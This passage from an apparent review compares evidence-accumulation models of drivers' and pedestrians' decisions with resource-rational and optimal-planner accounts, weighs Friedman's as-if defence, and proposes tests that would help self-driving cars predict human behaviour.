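The data do not support every part of this account. According to Bontje and colleagues, a later study of left turns and a study of overtaking found that a falling bound did not improve the fit. Two other studies estimated bounds separately for different time gaps and found that people needed the least evidence at intermediate gaps. A bound that simply falls as the gap closes cannot produce this pattern. These results make it harder to claim that one simple cost explains them all, but they don't refute resource rationality, because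 the costs may differ between tasks.

The researchers also did not derive the bounds or risk thresholds from a measured cost of thinking. Zgonnikov and colleagues chose the shape of their falling bound for simplicity and fitted it to the drivers' behaviour, and Siebinga and colleagues fitted the risk thresholds too. If we can choose the cost of thinking after seeing the behaviour, almost any shortcut will count as optimal for some cost. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem with rewards, and it gets worse when the cost of thinking is also unknown.

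A proper test would set the penalty for planning effort in advance. For example, researchers could give drivers a second task that makes planning harder, predict how much longer they should keep an old plan, and then measure how long they keep it. In related 2026 experiments by Ma and colleagues that the review covers, pedestrians under greater mental load responded more weakly to the evidence, and recordings of their brain activity supported this interpretation. This suggests that load limits how well people process evidence, but it does not show that they adapt to the limit in the best possible way.

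### Predicting people as if they optimised

Another defence of modelling people as optimal planners works even if people do not optimise at all. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player knows the complicated formulas for the balls' paths, although no player works them out. He judged such assumptions by whether their predictions are accurate enough for their purpose. By this standard, a realistic account of a driver's thinking is useful to a self-driving car only if it improves the car's predictions of what the driver behind it will do.

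The left-turn choices support this argument. Two simpler accumulation models with fixed bounds predicted who would go as accurately as the full model did, although they got the response times wrong. In a 2025 study by Tian and colleagues, a discrete-choice model with a perceptual threshold matched pedestrians' behaviour in more conditions than an accumulation model did. Discrete-choice models are closely related to noisy rationality. However, the accumulation model was at a disadvantage because the researchers took its parameters from earlier work without refitting them.

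But the as-if defence holds only if the model predicts what drivers do, whatever goes on in their minds. The motorway agents did not match human behaviour, because they crashed where human drivers had changed lanes safely. The planner also predicts braking too early, so a car that relies on it may merge into a gap that is not there.

Designers can fix the planner's failures one at a time, for example by distorting small probabilities, as the risk-aware model does, or by adding perceptual noise. They can also add a reaction time, but it would have to vary with the traffic, because drivers in recorded emergencies responded sooner when danger built up faster. A planner with such a delay might predict people well, but the delay would then function as an accumulator, and the assumption of optimality would not explain when people respond.

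Zgonnikov and colleagues compared their left-turn model only with simpler accumulation models. Researchers could fit a planner that optimises over a horizon, with a variable delay, to the same data and test both it and the accumulation model on time gaps not used in the fitting. If the planner predicted choices and response times as well as the accumulation model did, car designers would have little practical reason to prefer the accumulation model for that manoeuvre.
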